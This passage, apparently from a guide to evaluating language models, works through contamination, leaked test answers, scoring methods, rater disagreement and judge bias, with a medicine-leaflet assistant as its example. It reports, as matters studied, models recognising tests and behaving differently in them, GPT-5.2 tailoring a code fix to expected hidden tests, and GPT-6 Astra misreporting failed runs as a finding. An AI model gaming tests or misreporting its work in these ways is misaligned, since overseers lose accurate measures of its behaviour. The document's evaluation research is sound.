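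The developers followed the model's scores throughout this phase of training and noticed nothing odd. Its GPQA Diamond score rose gradually from 32.3 to 43.4. This 11.1-point gain looked normal because the model also gained 9.0 points on the science and mathematics part of MMLU and 18.3 on HumanEval, a programming test. Nobody can tell from these curves how much of the GPQA Diamond gain came from the leak. Before the correction, the consortium had credited its training data with a 9.6-point lead on GPQA Diamond over a model with the same architecture, according to The Decoder's *German AI consortium releases Soofi S, an open 30B model* (2026).

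People outside the project discovered the leak by reading the training data, which the consortium had published. A developer that kept its data private could have made the same mistake and still be reporting the score. Droste and colleagues withdrew their GPQA results, recalculated the averages for every model they had compared and found the rankings unchanged. The Decoder reports that Ellamind, a company in the consortium, confirmed the results with test data it had held back. This is useful evidence, but a test by someone outside the project would have been more convincing.

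The consortium now checks each dataset against a list based on the dataset's original publication, and also searches the final training data for overlap. The list should prevent another leak like this one, which the overlap search alone might miss because the leaked questions were reworded and some were in another language.

Evaluators who can't see the training data can rewrite the test items and compare scores on the two versions. A model that answers the published version of a question but fails an equivalent one has probably memorised something, though the rewritten question may be harder. A model that was trained on paraphrases, as Soofi S was, may pass both.

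Another method is to compare performance on test items that closely resemble the training text with performance on items that don't. A 2024 study by Riddell, Ni and Cohan, which Ganhotra cites, found a gap of between 32% and 62.5% on two programming benchmarks. Memorisation could explain the gap, but so could common programming problems being both easier and more frequent on the web.

### Finding the answer during the test

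BrowseComp tests whether a model can find obscure facts on the web, but some web pages give away its answers. So Anthropic blocks a list of pages and searches the model's records for answers it reached in unintended ways.

In March 2026, an improved search found leaks that the original search had missed. A correction in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 covers 11 of them, from a set-up in which several copies of the model work together. Anthropic blocked the leaks and reran those 11 questions. The model got eight right, and its score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%. Anthropic also found 11 leaks for the smaller Claude Sonnet 4.6, which got five right on the second attempt. Its score fell from 82.62% to 82.07%.

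The reruns show that a model that finds a leaked answer can sometimes answer correctly without it. When only one copy of the model worked on a question, Anthropic skipped the rerun and marked the suspect answers wrong, three for Opus and nine for Sonnet. This lowered their scores by 0.24 and 0.71 points and may have been slightly too harsh. All these corrections are small, but they include only the leaks that Anthropic's software caught, and its first version had missed some. If the health service's assistant can search the web, the evaluators should record which pages it opens and keep their own questions offline.

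### New questions and private questions

A model can't have memorised a question that didn't exist when its training ended. LiveCodeBench, one of the benchmarks Ganhotra discusses, records the dates of the programming problems it collects, so evaluators can test a model only on recent ones. This method is imperfect because a new problem may be an old one with different names, and different parts of the training data can end at different dates. The web pages used to train Claude Opus 4.6 go up to May 2025, for example, but Anthropic also trained it on material from contractors and from users who had opted in, some of which may be more recent.

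New questions can also be harder than old ones. If A does worse on this year's leaflets, it may have memorised last year's, or this year's medicines may be more complicated to take. Difficulty is the more likely cause if B's score drops by the same amount, but if only A's score drops, the evaluators should suspect that last year's leaflets were in its training data.

Evaluators can also keep their questions secret. After retiring SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI called for more privately written tests and pointed to GDPVal, for which professionals write tasks from their own fields and trained reviewers grade the results. But running a secret test usually means sending the questions to the developer's computers, so the evaluator has to trust the developer not to keep them. Outsiders also can't look for mistakes in a test they can't see. Ganhotra points out that OpenAI announced a score of 73.1%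 for GPT-5.5 on an internal programming benchmark without disclosing anything about its contents.

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) appears to undermine the case for private tests. The study measured *saturation*, the point at which the best models score so similarly that a benchmark can't reliably rank them, and found no statistically meaningful difference between private and public benchmarks. For each of 60 benchmarks, the researchers divided the gap between the best and fifth-best scores by the standard error of that gap (roughly, how far chance would typically move it). If the result is R, their saturation index is exp(−R²), which approaches 1 as the gap becomes small relative to its standard error. The index was 0.7 or higher for 29 of the benchmarks.

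Only four of the 60 benchmarks were private, however, so the study could easily have missed a real advantage. More importantly, a test can saturate without leaking. If five models have all mastered a secret test, its index will be close to 1 even though none of them has seen the questions. The study gives good reason to expect that a private test will eventually stop distinguishing the best models, but no reason to make the test public.

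The figure of 29 also depends on a debatable choice. To stop huge benchmarks from dominating, Akhtar and colleagues replaced the number of items with its square root, so a test with 10,000 items counts as if it had 100. If the best model scores 90% on such a test and the fifth-best scores 88%, the index is 0.82, which makes the test saturated. With the full 10,000 items, the index would be almost zero. When they recalculated the index with full item counts, only 18.3% of the benchmarks stayed in the same saturation band out of five. The order of the benchmarks hardly changed (a rank correlation of 0.92), so their comparisons between benchmarks are more reliable than the total of 29.

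Older benchmarks and those with fewer items tended to be more saturated. The 31 open-ended benchmarks were about as saturated as the 28 with fixed answers. The health service should therefore keep its questions private and plan to replace some of them every year, while reusing enough old ones to compare new models with A and B.

### How the mix of questions picks the winner

Questions can be entirely new to the model and still be the wrong ones. In the leaflet test, 320 of the 400 questions are simple, such as whether to take a tablet with food. The other 80 are complex, such as what to do after missing two doses while also taking an antibiotic. The two assistants have different strengths:

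| | Simple questions | Complex questions | Test mix (80% simple, 20% complex) | Even mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 85% | 50% | 78% | 67.5% |
| B | 75% | 70% | 74% | 72.5% |

If patients ask as many complex questions as simple ones, B is better by five points. Only the weights on the verdicts have changed. When a share c of the questions is complex, A scores 85 − 35c and B scores 75 − 5c, so the two are equal at c = 1/3. To choose between A and B, the health service therefore only needs to know whether more than a third of patients' questions are complex.

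This calculation, known as reweighting, multiplies the score on each type of question by that type's share in real use. It takes little extra work because the models don't have to answer anything new. But with an even mix of simple and complex questions, each of the 80 complex questions counts four times as much as a simple one, and so does any mistake the judge makes on it. Reweighting also can't show how the assistants handle questions missing from the test, such as those about a child's dose.

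Evaluators who write questions while reading the medicine leaflet tend to ask what it answers, in its own wording. Patients ask two things at once, make typing errors and leave out which medicine they mean. Questions from a pharmacy helpline or a small pilot, with personal details removed, would be more realistic. Even these won't match exactly, because the people who call a pharmacist during the day may differ from those who consult an assistant at night. Evaluators also shouldn't choose questions only by how often people ask them. Questions about overdoses may be rare, but the service would want a separate score for them.

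The same kind of reversal happens with real models. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines many benchmarks into a single index of capability. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 166 on this index and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164. On the software benchmarks alone, Fable 5.1 led by 167 to 164. The gaps are small, but a software company that looked only at the overall index would have picked the model that scored lower on software.

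Experts disagree about which mix of questions is right for a general test. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, criticise GDPVal and similar tests for choosing fields of work by their share of the economy. Their benchmark has 206 tasks from fields where they expect advanced AI to matter most, such as chip design and quantitative trading, and deliberately leaves out government and real estate. That choice is reasonable for tracking the most advanced models, but a town council that wants help with planning applications would learn very little from the benchmark.

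### Tests on real work

An organisation can test models on its own work instead of guessing at the mix of tasks. Epoch AI did this with jobs its staff do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research, and judged the results by the standards it applies to employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best in the October 2026 round, each meeting 65% of the rubric's criteria on average.

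A human employee who met 65% of the criteria would have had the work sent back. The criteria a model meets may also be the easy ones. For example, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was studying too few tokens in a pilot experiment, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models. That report could earn marks on a rubric for its structure, charts and clear conclusion, even though the conclusion was wrong. Hong and colleagues found that models generally did better on clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than on tasks that needed judgement.

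In November Epoch tested six models, including the newer Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none met the employee standard. Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Fable, even though the two scored about the same on Epoch's benchmark index. A buyer who saw only the index would have had no reason to prefer either.

The finding that no model met the standard is weaker evidence against the models than it seems. Before the October round, Epoch removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably in one attempt, and Epoch now partly automates that step. If Epoch drops tasks as models master them, the models will keep failing at the tasks that remain. The tasks also come from a single research organisation, and the same models might rank differently on tasks from a law firm or a hospital.

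*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) covers a wider range of work. It tested AI agents on 240 freelance projects that clients had paid people to do, and counted how often the result was at least as good as the professional's. The best agent in 2025 met that standard on 2.5% of projects. Newer models do much better, so a buyer needs a recent result.

These tests are expensive because people have to compare long, varied pieces of work. Testing is easier for the health service because patients' questions are short. It would learn more by testing the model on a few hundred real questions than from any published benchmark.

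### When a model recognises the test

A model may also behave differently in a test than in use. Test questions often contain clues that they are tests, such as tidy formatting, invented names or an unusually neat dilemma. Developers train models on huge numbers of similar exercises and reward particular behaviour in them, so a model can learn to be careful in such settings without becoming equally careful elsewhere. This can happen without any intention to deceive if the model can detect a difference between the two settings.

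On the Django task, for example, GPT-5.2 recalled the "edit_only" parameter and then wrote in its reasoning, "Hidden tests will check new behavior." A programmer who had asked for the same repair might have received a feature they never requested, because the model was trying to pass a test. This is only one task, though, and OpenAI did not compare it with the model's behaviour for an ordinary user.

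Some models say when they suspect they are being tested, so evaluators can count how often this happens. The count can fall even if models still notice tests. Anthropic's system card reports that Claude Opus 4.6 mentioned being in a test less often than its predecessor, although other analysis suggested that it could often tell tests from real use without mentioning it. The blogger thezvi, who quotes this passage in *Claude Opus 4.6*, suggests that a model has to be capable enough to notice a test before it can mention one, and that a still more capable model may notice and not mention it.

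Anthropic has experimented with looking for a pattern of activity inside the model that goes with recognising a test, suppressing it, and running the test again. If the model then behaves worse, its original score probably overstated how well it behaves. However, suppressing the pattern may also disturb other things in the model, so a change in behaviour may have another cause.

The health service can't inspect the inside of a commercial model, but it can make its test harder to recognise by using patients' own wording, varying the layout and placing some questions in the middle of a longer conversation. During a pilot, it could also score a sample of the assistant's answers to patients and compare the pass rate with the rate on test questions of the same type and difficulty. If the assistant does clearly worse with patients, one possible cause is that it recognised the test, but the evaluators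 should rely on the pilot's figure whatever the cause.

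## Scoring answers with automatic checks and human raters

The health service now has to score each of the 800 answers to its questions. Scoring methods range from a program that compares characters to people who read two answers and pick the better one. Strict methods are cheap and give the same result every time, but they only work if the evaluator can describe the right answer almost completely in advance.

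### Exact match and word overlap

*Exact match* gives full marks to an answer identical to the reference and zero to any other. It assumes that only one string is correct, apart from differences such as capital letters that a program can remove first. Evaluators can often make this true by asking for a label, a date or a number in a fixed format. The health service could use exact match to test whether a model finds the maximum dose in a leaflet ("Reply with a number only"). But patients also want an explanation, which this test wouldn't cover.

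*Overlap measures* give partial credit for shared words. The simplest, word F1, combines precision (the share of the answer's words that are in the reference) with recall (the share of the reference's words that are in the answer):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

Suppose the reference is "Do not take this medicine with alcohol" and a model answers "Take this medicine with alcohol". All five words of the answer are in the reference, so precision is 1. The reference has seven words, so recall is 5/7, and F1 is 0.83. Another model answers "Avoid drinking while on these tablets", which shares no words with the reference and scores 0.

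BLEU and ROUGE, long the standard measures for translations and summaries, fail in the same way. BLEU matches runs of up to four words against the reference and penalizes answers that are shorter than the reference. ROUGE has several versions, and this table uses single-word recall.

| Answer | Word F1 | BLEU | ROUGE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take this medicine with alcohol | 0.83 | 0.67 | 0.71 |
| Avoid drinking while on these tablets | 0 | 0 | 0 |

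The obvious fixes don't help much. If the evaluators add a second reference, "Avoid alcohol while taking these tablets", and use the better match for scoring, the safe answer's F1 rises to 0.67, still below the dangerous answer's. If they ignore common words such as "do", "not", "this" and "with", the dangerous answer gets a perfect score.

Overlap measures are based on the assumption that answers with similar wording have similar meanings, and Chandak and colleagues note that such scores correlate only weakly with human judgments. They suit tasks where the wording itself matters, such as transcribing speech. They can also quickly flag when an update suddenly changes a model's answers, but they shouldn't be used to decide whether advice is safe.

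### Checking for a property

A *programmatic check* tests whether an answer has a required property, for example by running generated code. This can be easier than comparing the answer with a reference. Chandak and colleagues give the example of asking for a graph (a set of points joined by lines) that contains a loop. A program can check for a loop quickly, while comparing the graph with a reference graph takes more work.

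Using these checks means assuming that the property they test is what matters, or at least that its absence is always a fault. The health service could have a program flag any answer longer than 100 words or containing a number that isn't in the leaflet. A flagged number may be harmless, such as a helpline's phone number, so a person should look before failing the answer. Programmatic checks work well for mechanical requirements but poorly for anything that depends on how a sentence reads.

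### Matching the meaning of a reference

In *answer matching*, a language model reads the question, a reference answer and the new answer, and decides whether the two answers agree. Chandak and colleagues measured how much the reference helps, using difficult mathematics problems whose answers a rule-based program could check. They scored each method by how well its verdicts agreed with the program's, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. DeepSeek V3, a model with 671 billion parameters, scored 0.72 without a reference and 0.98 with one. A model with only 1.7 billion parameters scored 0.97 with a reference. A multiple-choice version of the same problems scored 0.26, mostly because models picked the right option for problems they couldn't solve without seeing the options.

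The choice of method also changed how the models ranked. Chandak and colleagues gave 17 models questions from MMLU-Pro and GPQA Diamond, first with the options and then without, scoring the free-text replies by answer matching. Without the options, scores on GPQA Diamond fell by over 20%, and the best model reached only 60%. Llama 4 Scout and WizardLM 2 dropped sharply in the GPQA Diamond ranking, and Gemma 3 27B fell on MMLU-Pro. GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku were among the models that climbed. Chandak and colleagues suggest that companies tune such models for conversation, where nobody supplies a list of options. All these models are now old, but a multiple-choice ranking could still mislead a buyer who wants written answers.

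Answer matching assumes that the question has one correct answer, however people phrase it. To meet this condition, Chandak and colleagues had to discard more than half of their questions, and the remaining ones came disproportionately from science and mathematics. The researchers also didn't test whether a model could fool the matcher by being vague or listing several answers.

A matcher can accept bad advice even when nobody is trying to fool it. For example, "Skip the missed tablet, never take two at once, and a glass of wine is fine" agrees with the reference about the missed tablet but adds a dangerous claim about wine. Answer matching is therefore best for specific factual questions, where the evaluator can also instruct the matcher to reject answers that add other claims.

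### Scoring against a rubric

When good answers can differ in content, evaluators can use a rubric. For the missed-tablet question, the criteria might be whether the answer tells the patient to skip the dose, warns against doubling up, and includes anything unsafe. This method depends on the rubric covering what matters and on raters interpreting it the same way. Yes-or-no criteria are easier to interpret consistently than a scale from 1 to 5, because one rater's 3 may be another's 4 unless the rubric describes each score.

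Lin, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *GrowLoop*, built rubrics for something much vaguer, whether a chatbot's replies seem human. They had language models study 50 cases that people had scored and work out what the scores depended on. This produced one rubric listing fatal faults, such as invented facts, that an answer either has or doesn't have, and another scoring 15 to 25 finer points from 1 to 5. They kept the two separate because a rubric for fatal faults should catch every one, even if it raises some false alarms, while a rubric for quality has to register small differences. The health service could likewise use yes-or-no criteria for safety and a described scale for tone.

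### Choosing the better of two answers

A rater who can't decide whether an answer deserves a 3 or a 4 can often say which of two answers is better. *Pairwise preference* uses only this choice, so it suits qualities such as style that are hard to define. To turn the choices into scores, evaluators often use the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each system a score r and assumes that

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)).

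Rearranging gives r_A − r_B = ln(P / (1 − P)). If raters prefer A's answers 60% of the time, the gap is ln(0.6/0.4) = ln 1.5 ≈ 0.405. Only the gaps between scores have meaning, since adding the same number to every score leaves P unchanged.

The gaps in score can also be added together. If A beats B 60% of the time and B beats a third model, C, 60% of the time, A should lead C by 0.81 and beat it 69% of the time. Ten models make 45 possible pairs, so evaluators can compare some of them directly and use the formula to estimate the rest.

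A win rate doesn't show whether the answers are good, because raters who see two dangerous answers still have to pick one or call a tie. The health service should therefore compare only answers that have already passed a safety check.

The formula also assumes that a single scale can represent everyone's preferences. Suppose three raters rank a brief, a detailed and a reassuring answer to the question about a missed tablet:

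| | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 | Brief | Detailed | Reassuring |
| Rater 2 | Detailed | Reassuring | Brief |
| Rater 3 | Reassuring | Brief | Detailed |

Two of the three raters prefer the brief answer to the detailed one, two prefer the detailed answer to the reassuring one, and two prefer the reassuring answer to the brief one. Each rater is consistent, but the majority preferences form a cycle. No scores on a single scale can represent this cycle, because the brief answer would have to score higher than the detailed one, the detailed one higher than the reassuring one, and the reassuring one higher than the brief one.

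Bradley–Terry gives all three answers the same score and so predicts an even split in every pairing, but one answer actually wins each pairing two to one. If the evaluators run a knockout instead, the order of the matches decides the result, because whichever answer sits out the first match wins. Evaluators should check the win rate for each pair before they trust a single ranking.

### Mistakes and different standards

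These three raters disagree because they want different things from an answer, not because any of them made a mistake. Similarly, some email users want unsolicited offers that others call spam. If most disagreement among raters comes from such differences in preference, treating the minority as wrong throws away information about what users want. Evaluators are right to remove disagreement if most of it comes from carelessness or ignorance.

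In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) looked for the causes of disagreement between raters in two collections of human judgments about pairs of chatbot answers. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs with four raters each, and HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 with three to five. They counted a pair as divided if the raters disagreed about which answer was better, leaving out pairs where nobody had more than a slight preference. By this definition, raters were divided on 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs. In 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs, some raters strongly preferred one answer while others strongly preferred the other.

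Zhang and colleagues read 100 divided pairs from each collection and drew up ten causes of disagreement. Three of them then labelled 50 more pairs from each to see whether they would assign the same causes. These were the most common causes, and one pair could have several:

| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Layout, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
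| A request with more than one reading | 20% | 22% |
| Taste in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |

They concluded that most disagreement comes from individual preference rather than raters' mistakes. The evidence is suggestive but limited, because their labels agreed only moderately (0.59 and 0.58 after correcting for chance) and they labelled only pairs that raters disagreed on. Pairs that raters agree on may differ in length just as often. If so, length explains less of the disagreement than it appears to in the table.

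Sometimes a single rater can see two defensible verdicts. *A Framework for Evaluating LLMs Under Task Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of judging whether the sentence "William is such a Cheesehead!" is derogatory. An American may read it as a fond name for a fan of the Green Bay Packers football team, and a Dutch reader as a slur from the Second World War. An answer key with only one verdict penalises a grader who gives the other. If a fifth of the items are like this, a grader that always gives a defensible verdict but matches the key on only half of those items scores 90% when it should score 100%.

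The usual way of collecting ratings hides these items because it forces raters to choose one verdict. If half the raters pass an answer and half fail it, they may each be sure of their verdict, or they may all think either verdict is reasonable and have picked one at random. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) proves that forced choices alone cannot distinguish these two cases. The paper recommends adding a clearly defined "maybe" option or asking raters to mark every verdict they consider reasonable.

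*Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* tests how much this matters by having eight commercial language models rate text on 11 tasks and checking which model each method would select as the best substitute for human raters. On a task about toxic comments, Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked first and Mistral Small seventh under forced choice. When every reasonable verdict was counted, Mistral Small ranked first, and Claude's decisions were 30% less consistent with the human ones. In the paper's conference version, which covers nine models, the largest loss is 31%.

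These losses are hypothetical because the human raters had only made forced choices. Guerdan and colleagues therefore tried a range of assumptions about how often a rater who gave one verdict would also have accepted the other. They could measure this directly for the models. When a model had chosen the negative verdict on a fluency task, the estimated probability that it would also accept the positive one ranged from 0.1 to 0.53 across models. If people differ from the models as much as the models differ from each other, forced choice could easily select the wrong model.

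Disagreement among raters also makes it harder to check a scoring method against human judgments. For *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) took 50 open-ended requests, such as writing a metaphor about time, with 15 answers to each. They collected 25 human ratings of each answer, and 25 preferences for each of ten pairs of answers per request. They compared the average human rating with scores from 56 language models, six reward models (which score answers during training) and four language-model judges. The automatic scores tracked the human ones less well when the answers were of similar quality or the raters disagreed.

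Part of this drop is a statistical effect. If evaluators remove the very good and very bad answers, the remaining scores are closer together, so an equally accurate scorer will show a weaker correlation. An average of 25 ratings is also less precise when the ratings vary more. But the drop still matters to anyone choosing between two good assistants, since most of their answers will be of similar quality. A scoring method that reliably separates good answers from terrible ones may be little help with that choice.

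### Clearer instructions and expert raters

Much of this disagreement may be avoidable, because many raters work from a vague question such as "which answer is better?" and some lack the knowledge to spot an error. If the instructions were precise and the raters were experts, most of them might agree.

Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) provide evidence for the first remedy in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*. The three doctoral students independently sorted 100 texts from each of 14 political science studies into two categories. Their agreement, corrected for chance, ranged from 0.87 on negative campaigning to −0.02 on emotive rhetoric. For one of the tasks with low agreement, they wrote clearer definitions and rules for mixed cases, then sorted the same texts again. Agreement rose from about 0.27 to 0.64.

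They had written the new instructions and had seen the texts before, so some of the improvement may come from practice. But most of the recent language models they tested also agreed with them more closely under the new instructions, with several reaching between 0.54 and 0.64. The models had no such practice, so the new wording probably explains much of the improvement. Agreement fell for two small models, perhaps because they handled the longer instructions less well.

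Agreement was still far from perfect after the rewrite. Across the 14 studies, the models disagreed with each other about three times as much on texts the three researchers had disagreed about as on texts they had agreed on. This suggests that some texts are ambiguous for any reader. Rules can force raters to agree on such texts, but may not make their ratings any better. If the health service told raters to fail every answer longer than 50 words, they would agree almost perfectly but reject many good answers.

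The case for using experts is weaker when the judgment depends on taste or prediction. In *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard*, Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026) studied nine experts who had scored business proposals on qualities such as innovativeness and market size. About three months later, the experts rescored some of the proposals. Only 37.5% of the scores stayed the same, while 37.5% rose by a point and 25% fell by a point. The sample may have been as small as eight scores, which would fit these percentages. No score moved by more than a point, so the experts changed their judgments only slightly.

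The same study tested whether experts can put their standards into words. The researchers adjusted a small language model to imitate each expert, first using only the expert's background, then adding the expert's stated criteria. In seven of nine cases, the model matched the expert's scores less often with the criteria than without them. This may be because the experts don't know exactly what they base their scores on, but it could also be because they wrote the criteria after scoring, or because the model was too small to use the criteria well.

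In *GrowLoop*, a fixed panel of experts agreed unanimously on only about half of the chatbot replies. More training in conversation wouldn't resolve their disagreements, because some experts wanted emotional support where others preferred restraint, and a short reply could seem cold to one and respectful to another.

Medicine leaflets are different because many disputes about them have a right answer. A pharmacist knows when a dose is dangerous, but a lay rater may not notice. The service can also settle some disagreements by setting rules, such as requiring any answer about an overdose to tell the patient to get help. Expertise and clear rules should remove much of the disagreement about correctness and safety. They will reduce disagreement about tone less, because patients themselves prefer different tones.

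### Majority votes and full distributions

When several raters score an answer, evaluators usually keep the majority verdict. This gives every answer a single label and limits the effect of one careless rater. But it also treats a 3–2 vote the same as a 5–0 vote, which can change which model wins a comparison.

Suppose five raters score two assistants. The first gets three passes and two fails on every answer. The second gets five passes on 80% of its answers and only one pass on the rest. By majority vote, the first assistant passes every time and the second passes 80% of the time. But only 60% of the individual verdicts on the first assistant are passes, compared with 84% for the second. If the raters represent patients judging whether an answer seems kind, the second assistant pleases more people.

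The same loss affects models that learn from the votes. Zhang and colleagues trained reward models on majority labels and found that the gap between the two answers' scores was about as large when raters were divided as when they agreed. Training on every individual rating didn't fix this. A different design, which predicts a spread of scores for each answer instead of one number, was better at distinguishing divided pairs from agreed ones, by 0.16 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

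Keeping the full distribution takes many raters, though, since three people can only produce a pass share of 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1. Guerdan and colleagues pointed out in 2024 that the distribution is also informative only if the raters resemble the eventual users and haven't made mistakes. If two raters out of five misread the leaflet, a pass rate of 60% doesn't mean the dose is 60% correct. And if one pharmacist spots a dangerous interaction that four other raters missed, both the majority and the average will give the wrong result.

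The health service should therefore treat disagreements about facts differently from disagreements about preferences. When raters disagree about correctness, faithfulness or safety, a pharmacist should check the answer against the leaflet and current medical guidance, and decide the verdict if the evidence allows. For tone, the evaluators should report the full spread of ratings.

Some answers will still be borderline on the pass standard. Nakamura and colleagues propose reporting two pass rates, one that counts all the borderline answers as fails and one that counts them all as passes. If 70 answers in 100 clearly pass, 20 clearly fail and 10 are borderline, the pass rate is between 70% and 80%. With that many borderline answers, a four-point lead like A's could grow, vanish or reverse depending on how the evaluators settled them.

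## Testing and correcting a language model used as the judge

To learn how far to trust the judge's pass rates of 78% for A and 74% for B, the evaluators need a *calibration set*, a sample of answers that both the raters and the judge have scored. It shows how often the judge is wrong and in which direction, so they can use it to correct the pass rates. However, the correction makes the rates less precise and can make a comparison between two models worse. The calculations below treat the raters' verdicts as the truth, although raters also disagree and make mistakes.

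### Agreement and kappa

A judge can fail a good answer or pass a bad one. *Sensitivity* is the share of acceptable answers that it passes, and *specificity* is the share of unacceptable answers that it fails. Suppose the leaflet judge has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.70, and 80% of answers are truly acceptable. Out of every 100 answers:

| | Judge passes | Judge fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
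| Acceptable | 72 | 8 | 80 |
| Unacceptable | 6 | 14 | 20 |
| Total | 78 | 22 | 100 |

The judge agrees with the raters on 72 + 14 = 86 answers. This sounds good, but a judge that passed everything would agree with them on 80. *Cohen's kappa* adjusts for the agreement that chance would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

The raters pass 80% of answers and the judge passes 78%. If they handed out these verdicts at random, they would both pass 0.80 × 0.78 = 62.4% of answers and both fail 0.20 × 0.22 = 4.4%, so they would agree on 66.8%. They actually agree on 86%, so kappa is (0.86 − 0.668) / (1 − 0.668) = 0.58. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance, which is the score of the judge that passes everything.

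Kappa still combines the two kinds of error in one number. In *Judge Reliability Harness*, Dev, Sloan and colleagues (2026) edited records of AI agents at work so that 16 broke a safety rubric and 16 satisfied it. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each judged 26 of the 32 correctly, but Claude caught 11 of the 16 violations and accepted 15 of the 16 good records, while Gemini caught 14 violations and accepted only 12 good records. These samples are too small to rank the two models, but they show why evaluators should report sensitivity and specificity separately. A health service would prefer a judge that catches more dangerous answers, even if it also rejects more good ones.

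*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) is the largest comparison of agreement with kappa. It tested 21 judges from nine providers on three benchmarks and collected about 541,000 judgments. On MT-Bench, where experts have compared pairs of chatbot answers, Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest kappa of any judge, but this was only 0.511, even though it agreed with the experts on 84.9% of pairs. The gap between agreement and kappa was 34 to 41 points for all 21 judges, and Norman and colleagues conclude that raw agreement greatly overstates how well judges can tell good answers from bad.

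Chance agreement explains only part of this gap. With two equally common labels, chance agreement is 0.5, so agreement of 0.849 implies a kappa of (0.849 − 0.5) / 0.5 = 0.70. With three equally common labels ("first is better", "second is better" and "tie"), the same agreement implies a kappa of 0.77. Ties may explain part of the remaining drop to 0.511, because the agreement figure excludes pairs that the experts called a tie and kappa appears to include them. If experts called 15% of pairs ties, the judge never did, and both otherwise chose each side equally often, kappa over all the pairs would be about 0.52. On RewardBench, which has no ties, the same judge had an agreement of 95.6% and a kappa of 0.898, a gap of only about six points.

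Evaluators should therefore calculate agreement and kappa on the same items, and choose a judge using items like their own. Llama 3.3 70B had the fifth-highest kappa on MT-Bench, which measures preferences, but came 20th on JudgeBench, which measures correctness. The health service cares mostly about correctness, so it can learn little from how well a judge predicts which chatbot people like.

### Order, length and repeatability

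A judge's errors do more damage when they follow a pattern that favours one model. *Position bias* is a tendency to favour an answer because of where it appears. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) had judges compare two similar answers to each of 80 questions, then swapped the order. GPT-4 gave the same verdict both times in 65% of cases, and Claude-v1 in only 24%. This was a severe test because the answers were hard to tell apart. Zheng and colleagues recommended asking the judge twice, with the order swapped, and counting a win only if the same answer wins both times.

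*Repeatability* is how consistently a judge gives the same verdict on the same item. High repeatability doesn't show that a judge is good, because a judge that always picks the first answer is perfectly repeatable. Norman and colleagues found two judges on MT-Bench that were highly repeatable but had position bias. Qwen 3 8B had a repeatability of 0.992 and Gemini 2.5 Flash had 0.988, where 1 is perfect. Their position biases were 0.192 and 0.125, on a scale from 0 (none) to 0.5 (the same position always wins). Claude Opus 4.6 had a position bias of only 0.004, but the more recent GPT-5.4 had 0.083, so evaluators can't assume that a newer model is free of position bias.

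A judge can have a low average position bias and still change many verdicts when the order of the answers is swapped. If it favours the first answer in some pairs and the second in others, the two effects cancel out in the average. MiniMax M2.7 had a position bias of 0.020 on MT-Bench, yet swapping the order changed 18.1% of its verdicts. Evaluators should count the changed verdicts as well as measure the average bias.

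The leaflet judge scores one answer at a time, so it can't favour an answer because of its position. It can still have a *length bias*, favouring longer answers whatever their quality. Zheng and colleagues tested for this by taking 23 answers that contained a list and adding a reworded copy of the list to each. GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 rated the padded answer higher 91% of the time, and GPT-4 did so 9% of the time.

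Recent findings conflict on whether length bias still matters. Norman and colleagues found almost none: for every judge, the correlation between verdicts and differences in length was below 0.011. But Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, added harmless padding to answers and measured a bias of about 13% for MiniMax models and 55% for the small Qwen3-1.7B.

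These results are compatible because the methods differ. Norman and colleagues compared answers whose length varied naturally along with their quality. They used one prompt and kept the judges' reasoning mostly switched off. Yang and colleagues changed only the length, and used a benchmark designed to mislead judges. Padding answers is the better test for the health service because it isolates the effect of length. The evaluators could pad 50 answers with a sentence that repeats what each answer already says, then check whether any verdicts change.

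They could test layout the same way. Dev and colleagues changed blank lines, spacing and indentation without changing any words. On two of the three benchmarks they tested this way, judges performed worse with the new layouts than with other changes such as paraphrases. The study used only ten items per benchmark, which is enough to justify running the check but too few to estimate how large the problem is.

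A judge may also favour its own answers. GPT-4's win rate was 10% higher when it judged itself than when humans judged it, and Claude-v1's was 25% higher, but Zheng and colleagues had too little data to tell whether this was a real preference. The health service can reduce the risk by choosing a judge from a developer that made neither A nor B. It should still measure the judge's errors on each model's answers, because that judge could also favour one style of writing.

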